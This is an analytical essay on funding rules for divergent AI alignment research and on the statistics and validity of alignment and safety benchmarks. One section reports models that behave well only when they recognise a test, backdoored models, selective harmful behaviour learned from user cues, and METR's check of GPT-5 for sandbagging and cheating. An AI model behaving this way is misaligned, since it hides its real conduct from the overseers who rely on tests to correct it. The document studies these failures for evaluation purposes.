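The average score still predicted citations only weakly. An advantage of 6.63 points is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would correspond to an accuracy of about 0.13 among the rejected papers if scores and citations were normally distributed. That is close to the correlation of 0.09 among highly rated NIH grants, and it was enough to do better than a random draw.

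The comparison with chance is less precise than the comparison with the average score. Wang treated two rules as practically equivalent if they differed by less than five percentile points, and chose this margin after seeing preliminary results. Lone support met this standard against chance when the extra places equalled 10% of accepted papers, but not when they equalled 5%. The rules ranked in the same order under three assumptions about the papers whose later citations Wang could not find, but lone supporters could still have been right about many of those papers.

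No reviewer in the study used a real golden ticket. Someone who can rescue only one proposal may choose it for reasons that never appear in a score, and reviewers give up nothing by scoring a proposal highly.

For a funder of divergent bets, the most important limitation of Wang's comparison is that it used average citation percentiles. Advocates of golden tickets hope for a few exceptional successes, which could occur even if the average ticket project did no better than chance. Suppose the papers' true quality followed a normal distribution and the gains in the table applied to it. If the standard deviation were 14% larger for papers with lone support than for papers with high average scores, both groups would contain the same share of papers good enough for the top 1% of all the rejected ones. If it were more than 14% larger, choosing papers with lone support would be the better way to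 find exceptional papers, despite their lower average quality.

Wang did not measure this, so the result does not rule out golden tickets for that purpose. But it does shift the burden of proof to funders that introduce tickets, because they give up a small but measurable benefit. They should compare the ticket projects with the next proposals on their lists.

### Choosing a rule for divergent bets

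None of these rules specifically favours unusual proposals. A lottery funds them, on average, in proportion to their share of the pool. If one in twenty qualifying proposals is unusual, a funder that draws 20 winners will get one on average, and more than a third of the time it will get none. Funding the next proposals on the list uses the information in the scores but also keeps any penalty the scores place on unusual work. A golden ticket lets a reviewer rescue an unusual proposal, but the reviewer can just as easily use it on a conventional favourite.

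Asking reviewers to look for risk may do more than a lottery to get risky ideas funded. The Austrian programme told its jury to seek ideas that could overturn accepted views. Among surveyed applicants, 57% of those the jury funded outright strongly agreed that their idea was risky, compared with 46% of those in the lottery and 40% of those rejected earlier. These are applicants' own opinions, and the first group had only 30 people. Still, the pattern suggests that the jury chose riskier projects than the lottery would have.

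A funder could also sort proposals by their assumptions before review, reserve some places for unusual ones, and rank each group separately by average score. Then, if reviewers mark down all unusual proposals by the same amount, the penalty doesn't affect which ones win. In the example with four rules, unusual proposals would have the same 20% chance as conventional ones, and the funder would still choose the best-scoring proposals in each group. It could settle near-ties by a draw.

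Reserving places for divergent alignment proposals may lead applicants to exaggerate how unusual their work is, and nobody has shown that reviewers can rank such proposals reliably. If these proposals score poorly because they are worse, the reserved places will lower the average quality of the funded projects. The wider spread of approaches may justify that loss if later tests can identify which projects succeeded.

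In the Alignment Project, staff drew up a shortlist of 101 applications before expert reviewers read the full proposals. A lottery among those 101 could have changed which of them won, but could not have helped an unusual proposal that staff had already rejected. To protect such proposals, the funder would have to reserve places for them, or draw some at random, before making the shortlist.

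## Funding that tolerates failure and stops weak projects early

A funder can also encourage unusual research through what it does after choosing whom to support. Wang thinks the clearest evidence that a funding rule produces more exceptional work comes from a scheme that tolerated failure for years, run by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder of biomedical research. The US energy research agency ARPA-E seems to do the opposite, since its staff review every project each quarter and can end those that fall behind.

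### The Howard Hughes investigators

HHMI appoints scientists instead of paying for particular projects. In the 1990s, an appointment lasted five years, the first review was lenient, and investigators who lost their appointment received reduced funding while they looked for other support. All investigators could change research direction at any time. HHMI has since lengthened the term to seven years. A standard NIH grant supports a defined project and has shorter review cycles, and the NIH renews riskier grants less often.

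*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. To make the groups comparable, it estimated each scientist's probability of an HHMI appointment from their record up to that time, and gave more weight to prize-winners with a high probability (propensity-score weighting). It then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments (difference-in-differences), which removes any constant gap in productivity between the groups.

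By these estimates, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's total number of papers by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI investigators also had more failures. They published 35% more papers that drew fewer citations than their least-cited paper from before the appointment, after adjustment for the papers' age. They changed topics more than the prize-winners did, and their papers had more novel keywords.

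The main doubt is whether HHMI caused these results or was good at picking people. Weighting can balance only what appears in a scientist's record, and HHMI's judges may also have known about promising unpublished work. In that case, some appointees would have written highly cited papers anyway.

Azoulay and colleagues argue that the extra failures are evidence against this explanation, since scientists who were simply improving should not have failed more often. But the investigators published 39% more papers overall and had 35% more failures, so the share of their papers that failed hardly changed, while the share among the most-cited 1% rose by about 40%. Scientists who were simply improving would probably have had a smaller share of failures, so the investigators still seem to have taken some extra risk, though less than the 35% increase seems to imply.

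An appointment also brought money and prestige, and the comparison cannot separate their effects from the effect of tolerating failure. A funder that copied only the lenient first review might therefore get a much smaller benefit.

### How ARPA-E chooses projects

The US Congress set up ARPA-E to support energy technologies too risky for industry to develop alone. The agency was modelled on DARPA, the American defence research agency. Its programme directors, who are technical experts on three-year terms, each design a programme around a technical target. Outside reviewers score the proposals and applicants reply to the reviews, but the programme director decides which ones to recommend for funding, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees.

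Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which the agency selected 31%. They compared the directors' choices with the proposals each programme would have funded if it had picked those with the highest average reviewer scores. Of 165 completed projects, 55% would not have been funded on scores alone. If directors had ignored the scores, the figure would have been close to 69%, the share of all proposals that the agency rejected.

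Directors also favoured proposals that divided reviewers. When two proposals had the same average score, the one whose scores had a standard deviation one point higher was 14 percentage points more likely to win funding. This result lost statistical significance when Goldstein and Kearney left out proposals with fewer than three reviews. A more robust finding was that directors liked proposals with at least one very high score and did not seem put off by a low one.

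They were also more likely to fund proposals that reviewers called "creative", even when average scores were the same. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because only 2% of reviews used the word and it was one of 15 that Goldstein and Kearney tested. Even if none of the words had any effect, there would be about a one-in-seven chance of at least one result significant at the 1% level.

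Some funding choices had little to do with individual proposals. Directors said in interviews that they wanted several technical approaches in each programme, and one battery programme funded new anode materials, new manufacturing processes and designs without lithium. Outside reviewers cannot easily judge whether a project adds variety because they each see only a few proposals. For an alignment funder worried about approaches that fail together, the need for variety may be a stronger reason to give one person discretion than any special ability to predict which projects will succeed.

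The low-scoring projects did about as well as the others in the short term. Goldstein and Kearney checked whether each project had produced a publication, a patent application or a sign of commercial progress, such as private investment. Three-quarters had produced at least one of these. After adjustments, projects with low average scores were 4 percentage points more likely to have done so. The 95% confidence interval runs from 10 points less likely to 18 points more likely, so they could still have been substantially less likely to succeed by this measure. When Goldstein and Kearney classified projects by their lowest score instead of their average, those below the cut-off were 14 points less likely to have led to a patent application.

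Even a precise result of no difference would not show that scores are useless, because directors presumably picked the low-scoring proposals they saw merit in, like the NIH officials who funded applications below the cut-off. Nobody knows how the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected would have turned out. Wang points out that the study also does not compare directors' choices with other rules for spending the same money.

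Directors may be right to favour proposals that only one reviewer supports, even though Wang found that such support was no better than chance. A director can read the enthusiastic review, discount a reviewer working outside their field, and ask the applicant about the criticisms. These steps could plausibly improve results, but the ARPA-E data are too limited to show whether they do.

### How ARPA-E changes and stops projects

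The law requires ARPA-E's programme directors to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations (National Academies, *An Assessment of ARPA-E*, 2017). Each quarter, they rate every project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed targets but can recover, and red if it has missed major targets and may not recover. They can then change the project's targets, budget or length.

In practice, only 25 of 440 completed projects ended early, although 39% were rated red in at least one quarter. At least 45% had a target added or removed. On average, budgets grew by $0.2 million and projects ran half a year longer than planned.

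The ratings offer some support for patience with struggling projects. After a red quarter, a project had a 34% chance of a better rating in the next one, so ending projects at their first red rating would have stopped many that seemed to recover. But directors can also make the targets easier, so some of the improved ratings may not reflect better research.

Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, found that directors changed projects more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects whose time or budget they cut were less likely to produce early results than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. This suggests that directors mostly cut the weaker projects, although the cuts themselves may have disrupted the work.

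Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues consider ARPA-style management suitable for research with a practical mission and early-stage technologies, in fields where the existing system of innovation works poorly. Alignment fits much of this description, but its progress is harder to measure than that of ARPA-E's battery programme. That programme aimed for more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram at no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour, and engineers can measure both. An alignment project's interim targets are usually proxies, so a director could end a good project for missing a target that poorly reflects its progress.

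### Protecting the researcher and freeing the money

Tolerating failure and stopping projects early seem to conflict, and a theory by Manso (2011), described by the National Academies, explains why. Short-term rewards and the threat of termination work well for people improving a known technique, but people exploring new ones need time and permission to fail, because exploration usually goes badly at first. Under a strict stopping rule, a sensible researcher would choose the safer project from the start.

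Tolerating failure and stopping weak projects early conflict less if the funder separates the person from the project. HHMI's long appointments let researchers try risky ideas without endangering their careers. Stopping a weak project frees its remaining money for something else. A funder could do both by guaranteeing a team's salaries for five years while paying for its experiments in stages. If the first experiments failed, the team would keep its jobs and start on another idea.

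Job security could also help funders stop weak projects early, because researchers with secure positions have less to lose by reporting that an approach has failed. Researchers who will lose their jobs when a project ends have a strong reason to present disappointing results as progress, and they usually know more about the project than the funder does.

ARPA-E protects the people who choose projects more than those who carry them out. Its programme directors leave after a few years whatever happens, so they have little reason to build a record of safe choices. A team whose project ends early loses the remaining money. So neither ARPA-E nor HHMI tests guaranteed salaries combined with staged experiments. The combination would save less where salaries are most of the cost, because the funder would still have to pay them.

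### Paying for research in stages

The option to stop can make it worthwhile to start a project that would be a bad purchase as a whole. Suppose an alignment project has an expected benefit of 10. Its first stage costs 2 and its second stage costs 10, so a funder that had to commit to both would expect to lose 2. But suppose the first stage reveals whether the benefit will be 16 or 4, which are equally likely. The funder can then pay for the second stage only after the good result, with an expected gain of

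−2 + 0.5 × (16 − 10) = 1

The first stage is a good investment because it gives the funder a chance to find out whether the second stage is worth funding. Half the time, the project will end after the first stage, and the money will look wasted even though it served this purpose.

Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, state the general condition for a project of this form. Let B be the expected benefit, s the amount by which the first stage can raise or lower it, and K₁ and K₂ the costs of the two stages. If the funder would continue only after a good result, the first stage is worth funding when

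B + s > 2K₁ + K₂

A more informative first stage means a larger s. In the example, s is 6, and the condition holds because 16 is greater than 14.

Weitzman and colleagues used a model with many stages to analyse American subsidies for making liquid fuel from coal. In 1980, estimates of the fuel's cost ranged from $24 to $80 a barrel. In their main case, a $10 billion development programme was worth continuing as long as the fuel was expected to cost no more than $11 a barrel above imported oil. At that cost, the industry would lose money on average, but the government could stop if the early stages confirmed that the fuel was too expensive. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) sets out the underlying theory, which assumes continual review. Weitzman and colleagues suspected that three or four chances to stop would work about as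 well in practice.

All of this assumes the early results are informative. In the two-stage example, suppose the first stage gives the correct answer with probability q and the wrong one otherwise. The expected gain becomes 6q − 5, so the first stage is worth funding only if q is above 83%. If early tests of an alignment approach are less reliable than that, the funder should turn the project down or find a better early test.

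### Which option to try first

Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) gives the best order for trying several options when each trial costs money and the searcher will use only one. The searcher may stop at any time and keep the best option found so far.

The solution gives each option a reservation value, z. If an option costs c to try and has an uncertain value X, then z is the number for which

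c = expected value of max(X − z, 0)

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the option would exceed z, counting zero whenever it falls short. Someone who already had an option worth z would therefore be indifferent between stopping and paying for the trial. Weitzman's rule is to try options in descending order of z and stop once the best one found is worth more than the z of every untried option.

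Two hypothetical options each cost 0.4 to try. One is certain to be worth 5. The other has a 10% chance of being worth 20 and is otherwise worth nothing, so its average value is 2. For the sure option, 0.4 = 5 − z, which gives z = 4.6. For the long shot, 0.4 = 0.1 × (20 − z), which gives z = 16. The long shot comes first because its z is higher.

Trying the long shot first is better because a success ends the search and saves the cost of trying the other option, while a failure costs only 0.4. The sure option's payoff of 5 would not end the search, because it is well below 16. The average net result is 5.74 with the long shot first, 5.70 with the sure option first and 4.60 with the sure option alone. Nearly all of the long shot's benefit therefore comes from trying it at all, whether first or second.

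The difference is similarly small in Weitzman's own example. A company is looking for a cheaper production process. Process alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Process omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. After discounting for time, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone is worth 19.7. The best plan nevertheless starts with omega and is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for the best plan that starts with alpha.

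An option's reservation value, z, depends only on its high payoffs. If the long shot's failures were worth 3 instead of nothing, its average would rise but z would still be 16. Greater uncertainty about the high payoffs raises z, and Weitzman concludes that low-probability, high-payoff options should be "prime candidates for early investigation".

The rule applies only if the searcher can go on to the next option. A funder who could pay for only one of the two trials, and had nothing in hand, should choose the sure option, which would bring 4.6 after costs, compared with 1.6 for the long shot. Weitzman also notes that a firm deadline favours less risky options, and that the rule does not cover parallel trials or options whose values are related. He thinks it plausible that, other things being equal, searchers should start with an option that is closely related to others, because they would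 learn about the others too. One example would be an early test of an assumption that several alignment methods share.

### How often a success must be recognised

Weitzman assumed that a trial reveals exactly what an option is worth, but researchers who finish an alignment method may not know whether it works. Suppose the sure option, worth 5, is a method developers already have, and the long shot is a new approach that costs 0.4 to try. If the new approach succeeds, tests detect the success with probability r. If they miss it, developers keep the existing method.

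A recognised success improves on the existing method by 15, so the expected gain from trying the new approach is

0.1 × r × 15 − 0.4

The expected gain is 1.1 with perfect recognition, but it is positive only if r is greater than 0.4/1.5, or about 27%. Below that level, the funder should not pay for the new approach, even though it would be the first to try under Weitzman's assumptions.

A small improvement in testing has no effect if r stays below the threshold. For example, raising r from 5% to 20% would still leave the new approach not worth trying. Once r passes the threshold, every ten percentage points add 0.15 to the expected gain. A funder who studied the new approach and the test separately could therefore reject both.

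If the new approach sometimes passes the tests even when it doesn't work, the tests must detect real successes more often for the bet to be worthwhile. Suppose developers replace a method worth 5 with one worth nothing whenever this happens. The table shows how often the tests would then have to detect a real success.

| Chance that a failed approach passes | Recognition needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 27% |
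| 5% | 42% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 20% | 87% |
| 25% | Not worthwhile even at 100% |

False passes matter so much because the approach has a nine in ten chance of failing, and the test is then useful only if it rejects the failed method. The table also assumes that adopting a failed method does no harm. If adopting one did as much harm as a success would do good, with a value of −20, the bet would be worthwhile only if fewer than about 5% of failed approaches passed, even if the test recognised every success.

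A bigger payoff or a cheaper trial lowers the threshold. With no false passes, a success worth 100 instead of 20 would need only a 4% chance of being recognized, and halving the cost of the original trial would lower its threshold from 27% to 13%. Supporters of ambitious research can reasonably argue that some projects are worth funding even when the tests for success are poor. But they still need some test, because an approach whose successes are never recognized (r = 0) can only lose money, however large its possible benefit.

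A test's value depends on how well it detects success in the new approach itself. A benchmark built for chatbots could have an r near zero for the modular system, however often researchers ran it. The planted-fault test in the funder's pile would make the modular system a better bet only if the test's designers could plant and detect faults in modular systems too.

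## What better measurement of alignment methods can and cannot buy

Developers can test finished alignment methods to pick the best one and to decide whether it works well enough to rely on. Money spent on testing can help with both, but how much it helps depends on why the tests go wrong. Repeating or enlarging a test reduces sampling error, but it doesn't remove validity error, which occurs when the test measures the wrong thing.

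### How many test items it takes

Suppose researchers train a model with an alignment method, give it n test items and record the share it passes, p. If the items are independent draws from a large pool, the standard error of the pass rate is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 test items and 1.6 points with 1,000. Halving the standard error always takes four times as many items.

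Comparing two methods takes more items, because both pass rates contain error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of δ between two pass rates near p, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

items for each method. At a pass rate of 50%, that is about 1,570 items per method for a gap of 5 percentage points and 9,800 for a gap of 2 points.

Giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one, as Miller (2024) recommended in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, can lower these numbers. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the number needed, so about 785 shared questions would be enough to detect the 5-point gap. In his own example, Miller calculated that a test needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point gap, and he advised test makers to write at least 1,000. He assumed that sharing questions cut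 the variance by a third, but with his inputs it should have been half, which lowers the requirement to about 730. The example also left out the randomness in a model's individual answers, which would raise the requirement. With pass-or-fail results and different questions for each method, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 4,360 questions per method.

Asking each question several times helps less than adding questions. In another of Miller's examples, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, but even unlimited repetition cuts it by only two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

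Grouped questions also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller allowed for the grouping, the standard error was three times what the simple formula gives, which makes the test about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. An alignment benchmark made of many variations on a few scenarios would have the same weakness.

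Most test makers have ignored such statistics. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from conferences held between 2018 and 2024 and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Nearly all of these benchmarks came before Miller's advice, but *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and still found that they typically give a single figure without a confidence interval.

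Showing that a method almost never fails takes far more test items than comparing two methods. If a model passes all n items, researchers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one failure in 10,000 would take about 30,000 items with no failures.

Larger tests raise the selection gain (G) only by reducing sampling error. The table shows G for ten approaches with a spread of 1 and an initial measurement error of 1, for different shares of that error due to sampling.

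| Share of the error's variance that comes from sampling | G now | G with four times as many items | G with unlimited items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.09 | 1.38 | 1.54 |
| 50% | 1.09 | 1.21 | 1.26 |
| 10% | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.12 |

### When a test measures the wrong thing

Evidence from safety benchmarks suggests that validity error is often the larger part of the error. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied five benchmarks that all base their categories of harm on AI companies' usage policies. They separated each benchmark into its prompts and its scorer, meaning the judge model with its instructions and pass mark. They gave every set of prompts to 13 open models and ran every scorer on the answers. Because all the scorers judged the same answers, random variation in the answers could not explain the differences between scorers.

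The scorer from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, classified 97% of answers to that benchmark's prompts as unsafe, while the scorer from another, JailbreakBench, classified about 12% of the same answers as unsafe. Across the study, a model's unsafe rate varied by a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points when the scorer changed and 9.9 when the prompts changed. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the difference between these figures only suggestive, but both are far larger than the 1.6 points of sampling error in a test with 1,000 items.

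The rankings changed too, although they were fairly stable at the extremes. Google's Gemma 2 always ranked among the three safest models, and two models deliberately modified to remove their refusals always ranked among the four least safe. But a model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 places depending on the prompts and scorer. These benchmarks could detect a drastic change to a model's safety but could not reliably order the models in the middle. Rival alignment methods may well differ by no more than those middle models do.

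Agreement between benchmarks would not prove them right either. Three of the five used the same judge model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, so they could share its mistakes.

Researchers also want to know whether a score predicts what a model will do later. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) took 11 models with known scores on seven safety benchmarks and trained them further with reinforcement learning. The reward came from simulated users, half of whom preferred short-sighted answers, such as encouragement to take up smoking. The team measured, in three settings, how much more harmfully each model learned to treat these users than the other half.

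This gave 21 correlations between a benchmark score and learned harm. Only three were statistically significant, and in one of those the models with safer scores learned to do more harm. The strongest correlation was −0.87, for a sycophancy benchmark in a setting where users asked about trying something harmful for the first time. The same benchmark had a correlation of +0.31 in a setting modelled on therapy. The correlations for a jailbreak benchmark were all between −0.09 and +0.21, and running it with ten times as many prompts would hardly have changed that. The study covered only 11 models, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.6 in magnitude to be significant, and the study could easily have missed moderate predictive value. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

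Some benchmarks fail because they test a model's knowledge rather than its behaviour. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) notes that a model can answer correctly that lying is wrong and still lie when telling the truth has drawbacks. The paper tests 37 behaviours in scenarios where behaving well has a downside. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others, which suggests a general alignment factor. If that holds widely, testing a few behaviours could give developers some information about the rest.

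A single score can hide important differences. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined whether HarmBench, a widely used test of whether models refuse harmful requests, measures one underlying trait. Assuming several traits predicted models' responses far better than assuming one. Distinct traits can still tend to occur together, but an alignment method that improved only one of them could raise the overall score and leave the others unchanged.

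A benchmark's score also depends on its mix of questions. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of each kind of harmful request that a model does not refuse by how often real users make that kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 95.1% of hateful requests and 84.8% of sexual ones. Given their estimates of how common each kind is, unrefused sexual requests would make up about 0.9% of all queries, about 130 times the share for hateful ones. The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its own inputs. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds, the same improvement in either would raise the score by the same amount.

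### Models that behave differently under test

Even well-chosen test questions can mislead if the model can tell a test from real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of real uses but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of test questions. The test will show a failure rate of 2%. With 10,000 questions, the standard error would be only 0.14 percentage points, but the estimate would be 18 points below the failure rate in real use.

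The ranking of methods can be wrong for the same reason. If method A cuts the model's misbehaviour in real use from 20% to 10%, the test will show a failure rate of 1%. If method B leaves misbehaviour at 20% but the model now recognises 99% of test items, the test will show 0.2%. Method B scores better although it has made real use no safer, and a larger test would make researchers more confident in the wrong choice.

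Models can learn to behave well in some situations and badly in others. Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoored models that would have seemed fine to a tester who did not know the trigger. Eshuijs and colleagues found selective bad behavior without planting a trigger. In two of their three settings, only the way users wrote indicated which of them would reward harmful answers, and some models learned to use this clue. Models could also learn to behave differently when a prompt looks artificial, although neither experiment tested this.

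One way to look for such behaviour is to read what a model writes as it reasons. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had an AI review the model's reasoning (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025). The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it also found many cases of cheating. METR gained further confidence from OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. Newer models are harder to check this way because they do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

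Researchers could also vary how artificial a test looks. If a method's pass rate falls as the prompts become more realistic, the rate on the artificial prompts is probably misleading. Such an experiment might need no more items than an ordinary test, but researchers would have to design prompts that differ only in realism.

### Measuring more capable models

Researchers can check the answers to most tests of ability, which should make ability easier to measure than alignment, but it is getting harder to keep these tests informative. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because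 the model could do nearly all the tasks and few of them were very long, so adding more short tasks would have done little to narrow it.

Decisions about the analysis also matter more when models can complete nearly all of a test's tasks. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical model that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. The choice of tasks matters too. When METR (2026) updated its task set in January, its estimate of the horizons' doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

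*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) compares two kinds of error in the times people took on METR's tasks. METR's original analysis treats the average time for each task as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in these times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than the horizons themselves. Similarly, a biased alignment test could rank methods correctly even if it overrated them all.

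Equal gains on a scale can also represent unequal improvements. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An alignment score could have the same problem if a gain from 50% to 60% meant much less than one from 90% to 100%.

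In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported METR's finding that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR had added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than those in its original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Preparing such tasks takes a lot of expert time. Having two experts attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours.

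### Clearing a method for use

Developers who are deciding whether to rely on a method need to know how likely it is to work, given that it passed its tests. Let π be the share of all candidate methods that work, s the chance that a working method passes, and f the false-pass rate, meaning the chance that a failing method passes. The share of passing methods that work is then

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

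Suppose a test passes 90% of alignment methods that work and 30% of those that don't. If 20% of the methods tested work, 43% of those that pass will work. If only 5% work, as one might expect of long shots, that share falls to 14%, even though the test is the same. To bring it back to 43%, the test would have to pass only about 6% of the methods that don't work.

| Share of methods that work | Share of passing methods that work, with 30% false passes | False-pass rate needed for 43% | False-pass rate needed for 90% |
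|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 30% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 25% | 13% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 14% | 6% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 3% | 1.2% | 0.1% |

A funder who supports more long shots therefore needs stricter tests. Ten conventional methods, of which two work on average, would produce 1.8 correct passes and 2.4 false ones. Ten long shots would add 0.45 correct passes and 2.85 false ones. If developers treated all passes alike, the share of adopted methods that worked would fall from 43% to 30%.

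Requiring several passes makes a test stricter if its errors are mostly luck. If all of its errors are luck and a method must pass three times, the false-pass rate falls from 30% to 2.7%, and the share of passing long shots that work rises from 14% to 59%. But suppose 20% of failing methods have a fault the test cannot detect, so they always pass, and luck accounts for the other ten percentage points. Requiring three passes then lowers the false-pass rate only to about 20%, and only 16% of the long shots that pass will work. In both cases, developers would reject 27% of the working methods instead of 10%.

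Developers could instead raise the pass mark. If the scores of working and failing methods follow normal distributions with equal standard deviations, a higher mark could bring the share for long shots back to 43%, but it would also reject about half of the methods that work. To reach 43% while still passing 90% of working methods, developers would need a test that separates the two groups better.

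Before anyone can rely on a test's low false-pass rate, researchers have to measure that rate by applying the test to methods already known to fail. The sample size is the number of failing methods, regardless of how many test items each one faces. To be 95% confident that the false-pass rate is below 6%, researchers would have to test 49 failing methods and catch every one.

Everyone agrees that a few alignment methods have failed, but only a few. This is a good argument for the planted-fault test the funder is considering, because it can supply many cases in which researchers know whether a method worked. The results would still be misleading if planted faults are easier to detect than faults that arise in ordinary training.

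### New kinds of test

An evaluation budget can pay for running existing tests more often or for inventing tests for behaviour that no current test detects. Running existing tests more often reduces sampling error by a predictable amount, at a predictable cost. Inventing a new test is research and may fail.

Such research can still be the better use of money. In the case where only a tenth of the error's variance comes from sampling, unlimited test items would raise the selection gain by 0.03, while a new test that halved the validity error would raise it by 0.25. At equal cost, trying to develop the new test would have the higher expected gain even with a one-in-eight chance of success.

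Test makers have mostly chosen safer projects. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed covered only risks that researchers already understood. Only two were designed to find risks that nobody had foreseen. As with other ambitious research, a funder has to choose among proposals for tests of unforeseen risks before anyone knows which will work.

AI systems do not yet seem able to design useful evaluations by themselves. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful, though the same models had become very good at tasks with answers that a computer can check.

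New benchmarks also need to be checked. For the suite in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), researchers examined about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate benchmark. They accepted a benchmark only if its labels were correct, it differed from the suite's other tests of the same failure, it ran in about 30 minutes or less, and the responses showed the behaviour in question rather than just confusion about the task. This is a quick way to find serious defects, but 25 correct labels in a row are still compatible with an error rate of up to 11%. An initial check also can't show whether the benchmark will remain valid once people or AI agents are trying to raise the score.

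A successful new test can help with every approach it applies to, while a successful new method adds only one approach. But the benefit is largest if some of the tested approaches work.

New tests can all fail in the same way, as alignment methods can. If every team builds benchmarks from written prompts and a judge model, the benchmarks may all miss a fault that appears only in long tasks with real tools. The argument for funding methods with different assumptions therefore also applies to tests.

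### Which alignment research is easiest to evaluate

Better tests help more with some kinds of alignment research than with others. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this in an essay on having AI systems do alignment research, where people need to be able to tell whether the AI's work is good. He describes three kinds of research:

- In some work, success means improving a number, such as a model's error in predicting text.
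- In ordinary science, researchers also have to interpret results and choose experiments, but predictions and further experiments help to settle disagreements.
- In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can mostly only think about an argument and debate it.

Carlsmith counts much alignment research as ordinary science, including much of the experimental work on today's models. Scientists have a good record of judging such work, and he expects it to be about as hard to evaluate as research in biology or physics. Conceptual alignment research includes overall safety strategies and ideas about threats that nobody can yet test. Einstein's theory of relativity would not count as conceptual in his sense, since it made predictions that others could check. He trusts human judgement of conceptual research much less because disagreements in conceptual fields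 tend to persist.

He concludes that AI systems should take on empirical alignment research first. They could run many experiments on AI supervision and interpretability, and people could use the results to evaluate conceptual work better. He is cautiously optimistic that building an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as top human experts will not require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

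Newsroom America reports that METR found models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, so AI help with judging conceptual work may arrive later than help with experiments.

Carlsmith considers the objection that experiments will not be enough for a superintelligent system, because it could take over as soon as anyone built it. He answers that researchers could start by only examining the system's internal workings, and that it would be easier to contain if they used it for nothing else. He also considers the objection that safety will require a deep theoretical understanding, and replies that engineers learned to build rockets and nuclear reactors largely with theories they could test.

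Bowkis and colleagues' argument about proxies suggests another reply, that researchers still have to judge how far results from weaker, safer models carry over. On this view, empirical alignment research has a conceptual part, which matters most when developers decide whether to rely on a method. Carlsmith accepts some of this, saying that any argument that such an AI researcher is safe must combine many kinds of evidence and is partly conceptual.

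He is probably right that empirical work is easier to evaluate, but the benchmark studies suggest that evaluating it is harder than he expects. The five safety benchmarks differed on the same answers more than physicists usually differ on what their instruments measure. A funder can reduce such differences by paying for better tests. Those tests would be less help in judging a new theory of how AI systems form goals. Such a theory might make no testable prediction for years, so the funder would have to rely more on proofs and expert criticism.

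## Experiments with AI agents doing alignment research

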